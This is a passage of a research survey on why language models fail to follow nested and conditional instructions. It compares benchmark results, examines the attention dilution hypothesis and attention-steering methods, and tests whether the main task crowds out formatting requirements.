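| Qwen3.5 397B, thinking | 68.1% | 59.4% | 59.4% | 76.5% | 58.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, no thinking | 58.0% | 50.7% | 39.1% | 70.6% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 46.4% | 36.2% | 33.3% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
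| Gemma 4 E4B | 43.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 43.9% | 30.4% | 17.4% | 23.5% | 12.0% | 18.0% |

The two weakest models, Qwen3-Omni and Gemma 4 E4B, did no better than guessing. Qwen3-Omni addresses about 80% of tasks without conditions, so if it picked a branch at random, it would succeed on about 40% of prompts with two branches, 27% with three and 20% with four. Its actual results are close to these figures, and Gemma 4 E4B's results are similarly close to chance. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 with thinking did far better than chance with four branches, but they failed about a third of the time even with only two.

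Most of the models favoured the first branch. With thinking turned off, Qwen3.5 397B addressed the right task 70.6% of the time when the right branch came first and 29.4% when it came third. The percentages suggest groups of roughly 50 prompts, so small differences mean little, but a 41-point drop is well beyond chance. In Vasileva's flat prompts, the order of the requirements had almost no effect. A model must eventually meet every requirement on a flat list, but with branches it can choose the first one that seems to fit without properly considering the rest.

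### Misjudging a condition or mishandling the structure

A model can take the wrong path because it misjudges a condition or because it draws the wrong consequence from a correct judgment. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, call these two steps testing and routing. They gave three small open models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat", with eight worked examples. The models were right 93% to 100% of the time, so even a small model can handle a single easy condition. The researchers then copied a model's internal state at one layer from one prompt to another. In the middle layers, the copied state carried whether the condition was true, and in later layers it carried the answer word, so the two steps happen at different points in the network.

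In a video test, poor input can make the testing step fail. Gemini and Doubao received one frame per second, but GPT-5.4 received only 50 frames per video because of service limits. The videos average about four minutes, so GPT-5.4 typically had one frame every five seconds and could miss a brief action. This probably lowered its score on nested instructions, where the conditions often depend on small details. On single instructions, its per-requirement rate was only seven points below Gemini 3 Pro's. The 7.6% result is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 follows nested conditions in general.

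But poor perception can't explain everything. When Liu and colleagues moved the right branch from first to third place, the video and the conditions stayed the same, yet most models did worse. Thinking before answering also raised Qwen3.5 397B's all-pass rate on nested instructions from 7.9% to 28.2%, a much larger relative gain than on single instructions. (Some of that gain may come from interpreting the video better. The InternVL3.5 models gained little from thinking, and some did worse.)

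*MM-CondChain* (2026) points to a bias toward treating conditions as true. It contains 975 chains of conditions about photographs, charts and sequences of app screenshots, each in two versions. In the unaltered version, every condition holds and the model should continue to the final question. In the altered version, a small change makes one condition false, and the model should stop there and answer a different question. On photographs, GPT-4o was right on 83.9% of unaltered chains and 12.8% of altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall, scored 73.9% and 45.0%.

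Many models evidently tend to assume that a condition holds. This would also explain the preference for the first branch, since a model that accepts the first condition it reads never gets to the third. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and did better on the altered chains, with 55.3% compared with 38.9%.

The same benchmark compares the effect of depth with that of each condition's difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash's combined score on photographs fell from 70.7 with chains of up to two layers to 47.2 with up to six. When the researchers replaced the conditions in the longer chains with simpler ones, the score rose to 65.3, recovering most of the loss.

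Replacing each video with Liu and colleagues' verified list of facts would be a direct way to separate testing from routing. Any failures that remained would have little to do with perception.

### Nested logic in plain text

Text-only tests avoid the problem of perception, though none has exactly the same structure as Video-IFBench. The closest is ComplexBench (Wen et al., 2024). On it, GPT-4 scored 88.1% when all of an instruction's requirements applied at once, 81.5% with one layer of conditions, 77.2% with two, and 69.4% with three or more. Claude 3 Opus scored 88.6%, 76.4%, 74.9% and 59.2% on the same four groups.

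The number of requirements doesn't explain the first drop in accuracy. Instructions with a single layer of conditions have about two requirements each, half as many as those without conditions. The results for three or more layers are less certain because they come from 46 instructions, which are about twice as long as the two-layer ones. Scoring also contributes to the decline, because a model that takes the wrong branch fails every question that depends on it.

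These percentages include lucky guesses, so Wen and colleagues also grouped instructions that have the same branches but require the model to follow different ones. For example, an instruction may require a description of a painting in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. A model that always answers in Chinese will pass with the *Mona Lisa* but fail with a painting of a horse. GPT-4 answered every instruction fully correctly in 14.9% of the groups with several layers of conditions.

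Later models do much better on text. In *LogicIF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned 426 programs into step-by-step instructions in ordinary English. The programs contain loops, function calls and "if" conditions, with control structures nested about three deep on average. Models had to carry out the instructions on given inputs without writing code. To pass, a model had to give the right final answers on every test input and correctly report intermediate values, such as how many times it had taken a certain branch.

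| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.9% | 89.7% | 74.1% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 81.7% | 75.9% | 51.1% | 69.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no thinking | 69.0% | 37.9% | 24.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.7% | 17.9% | 5.0% | 20.7% |

The levels of difficulty are not levels of nesting. The formula behind them is

$$\text{score} = 3D + 2F + C + 0.5L$$

where *D* is the nesting depth, *F* the number of function calls, *C* the number of decision points and *L* the number of lines. An average program has a depth of about 3 and about 12 function calls, so the calls add more than twice as much to its score as the nesting does. The decline from easy to hard therefore reflects longer and busier programs as well as deeper ones.

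Checking the intermediate values catches some wrong paths that checking only the final answer would miss. On hard instructions, GPT-4.1 mini got the final answers right 71.2% of the time but the intermediate values only 49.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues classified the errors and found that control-flow mistakes, such as taking the wrong branch or looping the wrong number of times, were among the most common. These mistakes made up 53.5% of Gemma 3 27B's errors.

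*AGENTIF* (2025) tested instructions from 50 real agent applications and also found that conditions cause difficulty. The best model tested followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely. However, each instruction has about 12 requirements, so errors on individual requirements could compound to produce a figure that low even without conditions.

The best evidence that a strong model can follow a long path comes from code. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested 14 models on predicting the output of short Python functions. Average accuracy was 58.5% when the program made at most one decision and 33.7% when it made more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with 99.3% accuracy overall and no decline as the number of decisions grew. It was correct on every tested input for 97.2% of the functions, so it wasn't just recalling one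 familiar result for each. GPT-5.2 did this for only 56.1% of the functions, despite scoring 99.1% on the original inputs.

Most of the decisions in these programs are loop checks, and code is more precise than ordinary instructions. Even so, if Gemini 3 Pro can follow dozens of decisions in a program, it can probably follow eight in an instruction about a video. Its errors on Video-IFBench more likely come from misjudging what happens in the video. Weaker models probably have trouble both judging the video and finding the right branch, since many of them also fail on text and choose branches by position.

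### A wrong turn compared with a missed leaf

If a model builds the right structure but misses one requirement inside it, the rest of the answer is still usable. When the headline of the news brief is too long at 75 characters, an editor can shorten it and keep the bullets. If the model follows the wrong branch of a condition, the whole answer is wrong. The shop can't fix a mistaken refusal by cutting it to two sentences, because the customer needs a different reply.

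Wrong turns are also harder to detect. Mao and Chen's checker can find a headline that is too long using only the response and the requirement tree, but a checker for wrong turns also needs the facts of the case, such as when the customer bought the kettle. A polite 45-word refusal would pass any test of form the shop wrote for that branch, so a validator would have no error message to send back to the model.

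Skill at one kind of nesting may therefore be a poor predictor of skill at the other. Gemini 3 Flash got very few of IFHierBench's deepest prompts entirely right, yet it had the second-highest all-pass rate of the models tested on Video-IFBench's nested instructions.

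## Whether attention is spread too thin

A prompt with several branches contains a lot of text that is irrelevant to the right answer, and the model processes all of it. The same happens with nested output. While a model writes the headline of the news brief, the 15-word limit on bullets is irrelevant but still in the prompt. One popular explanation for missed requirements is that irrelevant text takes up too much of the model's attention. "Attention" here is a technical term for a quantity that researchers can measure and change.

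### How attention works

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next token, it combines information from all the tokens so far, in both the prompt and the answer. Attention sets how much each of them contributes. The model computes a score for each token by comparing two lists of numbers, one for the current position (the query, *q*) and one for the token in question (its key, *k<sub>j</sub>*). A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

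$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad\qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of the lists. The weights are all positive and sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose some.

Suppose one token states a word limit, and its score is 5 points higher than those of the *n* − 1 other tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is

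$$a = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

Since *e*<sup>5</sup> is about 148, the token gets 148/(148 + 99), or 60%, of the weight when there are 100 tokens. With 1,000 tokens it gets 148/(148 + 999), or 13%, because its score is the same but the weight is split among ten times as many tokens.

| Number of tokens | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for 60% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 5.0 |
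| 1,000 | 13% | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.6 |

Dilution is therefore possible but not inevitable. As the last column shows, the lead needs to grow by only 2.3 points for each tenfold increase in length, and training can teach a model to give important tokens a larger lead.

Real models also have many sets of attention weights. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers with 32 "heads" each, and every head computes its own set. One head can put most of its weight on the word limit while others deal with grammar or facts. Early layers can also copy information about a requirement to later positions, so the model may still use the requirement when the weight on its original words is low.

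### What the hypothesis claims

According to the attention dilution hypothesis, a model misses a requirement because too little attention weight falls on the words that state it when the model writes the text it applies to. Low weight alone would not prove this, since the model might have missed the requirement even if the weight had been higher.

Versions of this explanation differ in what takes attention weight away from the relevant instruction. In one, the other instructions take it, and deeper prompts have more of them. In another, the answer itself takes it, because it adds tokens between the instruction and the current position as it grows. In a third, the parts of the prompt that don't currently apply take it, such as the headline rules while the model writes a bullet. The remedy would be fewer requirements in the first case, repeated reminders in the second, and a way to hide the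 irrelevant parts in the third.

### Attention in answers that break requirements

The best-known measurements come from *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which had models answer prompts from IFEval and ComplexBench twice, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. With reasoning, 13 of 14 models met fewer requirements on IFEval, and all 14 did on ComplexBench. The table gives per-requirement rates for six of the models.

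| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.9% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 38.8% |

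To find out why, they measured attention to the requirements. GPT-4o marked the words in each prompt that state a requirement. If *C* is the set of marked tokens and *A* the set of tokens in the final answer, the attention to requirements in layer *l* is

$$\beta^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|C|}\sum_{t \in A}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

where *a<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(*l*,*t*)</sup> is the weight on token *j* when the model writes token *t*, averaged over the heads in that layer. The measure leaves out the reasoning text, so it compares one final answer with another.

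Attention to the requirements was usually lower after reasoning. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on IFEval, the average drop was larger where reasoning had hurt compliance than where it had helped, particularly in the early and middle layers.

The general drop in attention is partly arithmetic, because when the model writes its final answer, its attention weights must also cover the reasoning tokens. The larger drop in the cases where reasoning hurt is better evidence, but it is still a correlation, and the clearest results come from a very small model.

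One of their other findings counts against simple dilution. If extra text harmed compliance by thinning out attention, longer reasoning should do more harm, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the length of the reasoning and compliance. In one of their remedies, the model reread its reasoning and its answer and could then revise the answer. This adds still more text, yet it raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate on IFEval from 57.7% to 74.3%, well above the 63.6% it scored without reasoning. (On ComplexBench, rereading made most models worse.)

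The subject of the reasoning may matter more than its length. When Li and colleagues read the cases where reasoning made a difference, they found that it often helped with structure, such as valid JSON or correct Markdown. It often hurt when the model planned the content and neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit, or when it added a helpful comment that broke a rule. In a nested prompt, reasoning might therefore help the model produce the nested structure but cause it to miss some of the individual requirements inside, though they didn't test this.

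Average attention over the whole answer may also be the wrong measure. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) estimates how much each requirement affects each token of a response. In one example, the prompt requires three bullet points, several uses of the word "barriers" and a postscript. The postscript requirement has its strongest effect at tokens 257 and 258, where the postscript begins. If a requirement matters at only two tokens out of 330, a model could ignore it at both, and average attention to that requirement would fall by only 0.6%.

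Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found more attention to the requirements in failed answers than in successful ones. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but both results can be true because Qi, Peng and colleagues count an answer as failed when it gets a maths problem wrong, not when it breaks a requirement. Attention given to the requirements is no longer available for the problem.

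Some requirements also fail even though they clearly affected the model's output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that forbid a particular word and compares the word's probability with and without the ban. When the word was already very likely, the ban lowered its probability by 90 percentage points in successful cases and by 19 points in failures. Dilution would predict the smaller drop in the failures. When the word was unlikely without the ban, the ban failed in 62 of 1,004 cases, and in those it raised the word's probability by 41 points on average. An instruction that received little attention should have had almost no effect, and more attention might even have made these failures worse.

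### Raising attention to the instructions

Researchers can test the causal claim by changing the attention weights while a model runs. In an early example, *Pay Attention to What Matters*, Silva, Ayed and colleagues raised the attention scores of instruction tokens, and accuracy on certain instructions rose from 29.4% to 60.4%.

A later method, SpotLight, intervenes only when attention is low. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, add up the weight on the instructions in each head and compare it with a target, normally 10%. If the current share, *ψ*, is below the target, *ψ*\*, the method adds the following amount to the score of every instruction token:

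$$b = \log\frac{\psi^{*}}{\psi}$$

For example, if the instructions have 2% of the attention weight, the method multiplies their part of the softmax sum by five. Their new share is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.98), or 9.3%. If they already have 10% or more, the method changes nothing.

They tried this on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All-pass rates on IFEval rose by 5 to 11 points for every model. On Harada and colleagues' prompts, which have ten requirements each, they rose by more than 30% in relative terms. On ComplexBench, the method helped most with formats, templates and punctuation and did not improve general qualities such as helpfulness.

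The IFEval gains are hard to interpret because the starting scores are surprisingly low. Llama 3.1 70B met 57% of the requirements without SpotLight and 64% with it, but Li and colleagues measured 85.6% for the same model without steering. The most likely reason is that Venkateswaran and Contractor had another language model rewrite the prompts to separate the requirements from the task. The rewriting may have made some requirements easier to overlook or garbled them, in which case SpotLight partly repaired a problem that the original prompts don't have.

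A simpler method adds the same constant to the score of every instruction token. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues tested this in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), using Llama 3 8B and 15 tasks, such as answering questions in a given emotional tone. The table gives average success rates for four of the task groups.

| Method | AI persona | Emotion | Question answering | Toxicity |
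|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 86.0% | 69.3% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| SpotLight | 79.0% | 92.7% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Constant boost | 92.5% | 88.0% | 62.5% | 62.0% |

Both methods produced large gains on emotional tone. The constant boost also helped somewhat with personas, but neither method improved question answering or toxicity. The instructions were simple, and Guardieiro and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work for longer ones.

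They also offer a theory of why boosting works, using a simplified model in which text activates "if-then" rules that compete for influence. Suppose *m* instruction rules and *k* other rules apply at some point, and the boost multiplies the weight of each instruction rule by *M*. The other rules then need more strength to override the instructions, by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{mM + k}{m + k}$$

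With *M* = 5, the factor is 1.4 for one instruction rule against nine others and 3 for five against five. Boosting therefore protects an instruction less when it makes up a small share of the rules that apply.

The theory also predicts that too much boosting will suppress the content the model needs for its task, and this happens. In one test, the prompt asked for a definition of art in a sad tone. With SpotLight's target at 20%, the model gave a gloomy definition, but at 40% it described its deep sadness and never mentioned art.

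These experiments show that attention to instructions affects compliance, at least in small and medium-sized open models from 2023 and 2024. They don't show that low attention caused the original failures, because emphasizing the right text could help even if the model's attention had been normal for the task. For example, SpotLight also improved answers to factual questions when researchers used it to emphasize the paragraphs that contained the relevant facts. Marking those paragraphs gave the model information about where to find the answer.

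Both methods also require access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses GPT-5.5 through an online service can't apply them.

### Competition between instructions

Boosting all the instructions together is a poor test of whether they compete for attention. Within a head, both methods multiply the attention weights of all the instruction tokens by the same factor, so the ratio between any two requirements, such as the news brief's 60-character and 15-word limits, would stay the same. The gains on prompts with ten requirements therefore suggest that the requirements were losing attention to the task and the growing answer, but don't show whether they were also losing it to each other.

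In flat prompts, there is little sign that particular requirements displace each other. If requirements of the same kind competed for attention, they should be linked more strongly than those of different kinds. On Vasileva's scale from 0 to 1, the average link was 0.087 for pairs of the same kind, such as two rules about vocabulary, and 0.067 for pairs of different kinds, a difference that could easily be chance. The order of the requirements also hardly mattered.

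But these results don't rule out a general thinning, in which each new requirement takes a little attention weight from all the others. The steady decline in her per-requirement rates fits this explanation, but it also fits many others, and she didn't measure attention.

Other studies attribute failures to attention without measuring it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model was right in all 100 trials when a 10-line prompt told it to work through the situation, task, action and result in that order. When the same steps were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching app, it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

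Jo calls this "instruction dilution" and proposes that the added instructions compete for attention, but leaves measuring this to future work. The paper also gives a better-supported explanation, which is that the longer prompt's instruction to lead with specifics encourages the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate test with the app, the model began one response with "Short answer: Walk", then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding 50 harmless lines to the short prompt in one version and only the instruction to lead with specifics in another.

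Failure labels can also be mistaken for measurements. *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, sorts 20,726 failures into categories that include "not perceived" and "deprioritized". The categories come from the text of the requirements and a judge's explanations, and the paper warns that they are not observations of the model's internal state. Low attention could cause a "not perceived" failure, but the label isn't evidence that it did.

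### Distance from the instruction

The evidence for an effect of distance is better, though it comes from conversations and long coding sessions. Venkateswaran and Contractor built 300 conversations, each with five questions and five requirements. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% over the conversation, but by 9.3% with SpotLight. Repeating the requirements before every question, which needs no special software, reduced the drop from about 20% to about 5%.

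Extra attention therefore recovered about half the loss. This fits the dilution hypothesis, but a long conversation also contains the model's earlier answers. If one of them broke a requirement, the model may have copied the mistake, and a reminder or a boost in attention could help it stop repeating it.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a single easy instruction over much longer outputs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. The file included an instruction to begin every function with the comment "// @tracked", which Claude Code never did without being told. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

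Lengthening the instruction file had no detectable effect on compliance, which was 60.0% with 25 lines, 65.2% with 100, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. The instruction's position in the file had no detectable effect either. This is evidence against the idea that length alone spreads attention too thin, but it is not decisive, because a session also contains a lot of code, and 500 lines of instructions may be a small share of the total.

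Compliance fell as the agent wrote more code. On average, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. At that rate, a model that starts at 75% compliance would be at about 63% ten functions later.

The details don't fit a steady loss of attention with distance. Compliance showed no overall downward trend in one task but declined steeply in another. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, its compliance in files for interface components fell from 98% early in the session to 14% late. It stayed high throughout in files for pages and layouts, even though the instruction was just as far away, so something about the kind of code also mattered. McMillan hadn't planned to test for the decline and noticed it while analysing the data, and the study didn't measure attention.

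Distance can have less effect on nested output because the whole news brief is shorter than many single functions, and the model writes it in one response. Distance could matter more in a long report with requirements on its last section.

### Parts of the prompt that don't currently apply

In *Attend to the Active*, Lv, Qin and colleagues (2026) study prompts with several sub-tasks, only one of which should control the output at a time. The sub-tasks may be alternative branches, steps in a sequence or parallel parts of an answer. The researchers hypothesize that the inactive sub-tasks still attract attention and interfere with the active one.

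Their method, ATA, first identifies the prompt's structure and extracts the sub-tasks. It then blocks attention between sub-tasks that exclude one another, so that the model doesn't blend their meanings as it reads. While the model writes, ATA treats the sub-task that attracts the most attention as the active one, if it stands out clearly and the switch fits the prompt's structure. For example, a model halfway through step two of a sequence can't jump back to step one. ATA then suppresses attention to the other sub-tasks. It does this in a single run, without retraining the model.

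Lv and colleagues report improvements for all three structures. Both kinds of blocking contributed, and the method still worked when it had identified the structure imperfectly. Because the method removes the supposed source of interference, this is closer to a causal test of the hypothesis than a general boost would be. It still doesn't prove that attention caused the problem, because by following the structure, ATA also does part of the model's work of deciding which sub-task comes next.

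Nested output would need a version that hides the other branches of the requirement tree but keeps every requirement on the path from the whole response down to the current bullet. While a model writes the second bullet of the news brief, for example, the requirements for the object's keys, the list of three items and the 15-word limit apply, but the two headline rules do not.

Other evidence suggests that irrelevant requirements often do little harm. Most models did well on the *LIFT* drafting tasks with outlines, although nearly all the requirements in those prompts were irrelevant to the section being written. Scores should have been lower if those requirements had drawn away much attention. Clear headings may help a model ignore what doesn't apply. The branches in the video test had no such markers, and adding wrong branches did reduce accuracy.

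### No measurements by depth

No published study seems to have measured how attention to a requirement changes with its depth in the output. Li et al. and Venkateswaran and Contractor both used ComplexBench, but neither paper reports attention separately for the benchmark's nested conditions. ATA tests nested structures, but its method concerns sub-tasks that alternate, not fields inside objects.

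The results on IFHierBench offer only indirect evidence about dilution. In the softmax formula, a token's weight falls smoothly as more tokens compete with it, so dilution should cause a gradual decline in accuracy as prompts get deeper and longer. Missing containers better explain the single drop in the per-requirement rates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Dilution could explain more of the steadier declines of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B.

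Gemma and Qwen are also open models, so researchers could test whether dilution explains their errors. They would measure the attention on each requirement's words only while the model writes the part that requirement applies to, such as the headline. They would then compare requirements the model met with missed ones of the same type and depth, and rerun each missed case with extra attention on the missed requirement alone. Dilution would be a good explanation if attention fell with depth, if it was lower for missed requirements, and if raising it restored compliance.

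## Whether the main task crowds out the requirements inside it

The headline-task hypothesis is that a model prioritizes the main task and drops subordinate requirements when it can't satisfy everything. It could therefore miss a requirement even after giving it plenty of attention. For example, when a user asks for a news brief with at most 15 words per bullet, the model may write a good brief but exceed the limit, because the limit is subordinate to what the user mainly wants.

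If this is right, compliance should fall as the task gets harder. A model that has to reconcile three conflicting articles should break the 15-word limit more often than one that summarizes a single short article. Compliance should recover when the prompt makes the requirement prominent. Leaves should fail more often than containers, because the word limit is further from the main task than the JSON object is. If the task always has priority, adding requirements shouldn't make the brief worse.

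### Adding a second task

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something later, such as buying milk on the way home. People are worse at it when they are busy, and *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) looks for a similar effect in language models. Mittal took 90 IFEval prompts, each with a writing task and a requirement, added other work after them, and used code to check whether the response still met the original requirement. The whole study used more than 8,000 prompts and three models.

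| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| A trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| A multiple-choice exam question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One grade-school maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three maths problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five maths problems | 82.4% | 68.5% | 87.0% |
| An article to summarize | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

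Compliance fell in every case, by 1 to 21 points, but it didn't fall steadily as the added work got harder. o4-mini's compliance fell slightly more with a trivia question than with a maths problem, and less with five maths problems than with three. Some of this is probably noise, since the margins of error for three and five problems are around 10 points either way.

The effect also depended on the type of requirement. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points, while compliance with bans on particular words stayed about the same in all three models. A model can apply a ban at every word it writes, but it has to retain the instruction about a closing phrase until the end. Each figure comes from only 18 responses per model, so the 50-point drop represents nine more failures.

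Mittal's examples suggest a simpler explanation than priority, which is that the model may apply a requirement to one part of the response instead of the whole. One prompt asked for a rap ending with "Peace!" and no words after it, then a summary of an article. The model ended the rap with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath. Another prompt asked for a speech with the entire response in quotation marks, followed by a trivia question, and the model put only the speech in quotation marks.

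Mittal read all 187 cases in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a requirement it had met before. About 90% of them fell into a category where the model typically followed the requirement in one part of the response and not in another. These models still applied the requirement, but too narrowly. That mistake is easy to make when a second task follows the words "Additionally, please also complete the following". A nested prompt states the scope of each requirement, so this kind of failure should be less common there.

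Familiarity with the test may also have raised the starting scores. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out that Mittal reused existing prompts word for word, and that such prompts can end up in later models' training data. If these models had seen the IFEval prompts in training, adding a second task would also have made the prompts less familiar.

### Making the task itself harder

Maths problems are a more direct test, because researchers can keep the same types of requirement while changing how hard the problem is. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) attached one to three requirements to each of 420 problems, which ranged from grade-school arithmetic to the AIME, a difficult competition for secondary-school students. They tested 23 reasoning models, and on average compliance with the requirements was highest on the grade-school problems and particularly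 low on the AIME.

This is what the headline-task hypothesis predicts, but the requirements may also have been harder to meet on harder problems. A 500-word limit leaves much less room for a competition solution than for a grade-school answer. Models also reason for longer on hard problems, and a model that reaches its output limit never writes the required closing phrase.

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) dealt with the first of these problems by scaling the word limits to the length each model normally wrote on each set of questions. They gave six open models one requirement per question, which applied either to the answer or to the reasoning before it. On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time in their reasoning and 57.3% of the time in their answers. In their reasoning, all six tended to comply less often on the question sets where they got fewer answers right.

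Their results suggest that compliance also fell sharply in the answers. For Qwen3 235B, compliance was 69.8 points higher in the answer than in the reasoning on grade-school maths, but only 26.2 points higher on the harder AIME problems. Unless compliance in the reasoning was better on the AIME, compliance in the answers was at least 43 points lower there.

The same pattern appears in programming. On *CIFE* (2025), a test of coding requirements, all 14 models met substantially fewer requirements on hard tasks than on easy ones.

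Compliance tends to fall as tasks get harder. This may be because the model prioritizes the task over its requirements, or because it lacks the capacity for both. The effect of reasoning may also depend on the model. Fu and colleagues found that compliance fell as reasoning got longer, and also when they forced a small model to keep reasoning. On *ComplexIF*, from November 2026, models consistently followed instructions better at higher reasoning settings, so extra work on an answer can evidently include work on its requirements.

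### Making the requirement prominent

Mittal also tested prompts that opened with the requirement, under the label "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and closed with a reminder to follow all formatting instructions. Compliance rose to 90–100% for every model and every kind of added work. In most cases it was higher than with no added work.

The new version also left out the original writing task, so this result supports the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. For example, a model that originally had to write an article in capitals and answer a trivia question now only had to give the answer in capitals. The average response to the trivia prompts shrank from 558 tokens to 248, and with only one task left, there was no second part in which the model could miss the requirement. Mittal acknowledges that the reminder version changed several things at once and that the study doesn't separate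 their effects.

A smaller experiment in the same study measured the effect of the closing reminder. The prompts combined one to five requirements with up to three maths problems, and each combination appeared with and without the reminder. The reminder raised the share of responses that met every requirement by an average of 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In one setting it lowered o4-mini's compliance by 20 points, a difference of only two responses out of ten.

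Fu and colleagues provide better evidence that prominence matters. They let a model finish its reasoning, added the word "Wait", and repeated the requirements just before the final answer. Qwen3 32B then met every requirement on 59.3% of the problems, up from 43.8%. The extra reasoning time probably didn't cause this gain, since forcing a model to reason for longer reduced compliance in their other experiment. But repeating the requirements can also make a model worse at the main task. Qwen3 32B solved 63.8% of the problems, down from 70.0%, and two smaller models lost 9 and 22 points of accuracy.

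### Requirements that damage the task

Qi and colleagues designed their study to measure this effect. They started with problems that a model had already solved and wrote requirements that its correct answer already met. If the answer had 20 sentences and never used the word "metal", the new prompt might ask for at least 18 sentences and forbid "metal". They gave each problem five requirements, one each on length, keywords, style, method and structure. In a manual check of 200 requirements, 97.5% were consistent with the original answer.

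Each model had therefore shown that it could solve the problem and meet the requirements at the same time. Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of solved problems that the model still solves once the requirements are in the prompt:

$$\text{SustainScore} = \frac{\text{problems solved both without and with the requirements}}{\text{problems solved without the requirements}}$$

A model that always put the main task first would score close to 100%, but none of the 21 models averaged that high. The table shows eight of them. The "linked facts" column covers questions that require combining facts from several sources.

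| Model | Maths | Linked facts | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.9% | 78.9% | 61.2% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |
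| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 65.3% | 65.6% | 61.6% | 64.1% |

One of the failures came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The prompt also required at least 18 full sentences, a step-by-step method, clear headings and no use of the word "metal". Claude correctly calculated the three numbers as 40, 36 and 46, but gave their sum as 86 instead of 122.

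Some of these losses have nothing to do with requirements, because almost any change to a prompt makes a model fail a few problems it had solved before. Qi and colleagues checked for this by rewording maths prompts to the same length as the constrained ones without adding requirements. The six models they checked lost 5.4 points on average from the rewording, which they call negligible, and 10.6 points from the requirements. About half of the loss in maths may therefore come from simply changing the prompt. Claude's loss of 3.3 points in maths is small enough that rewording alone might explain it.

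The larger losses in code have a partly mechanical cause. One prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a function named `are_intervals_intersecting` and to include the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini named the function `are_close_intervals_intersecting`. Its logic was correct, but a program that calls the function by the required name won't find it. Gemini could have used "close" in a variable name instead. It met the added requirement by breaking part of the main task, which is the opposite of what the headline-task hypothesis predicts.

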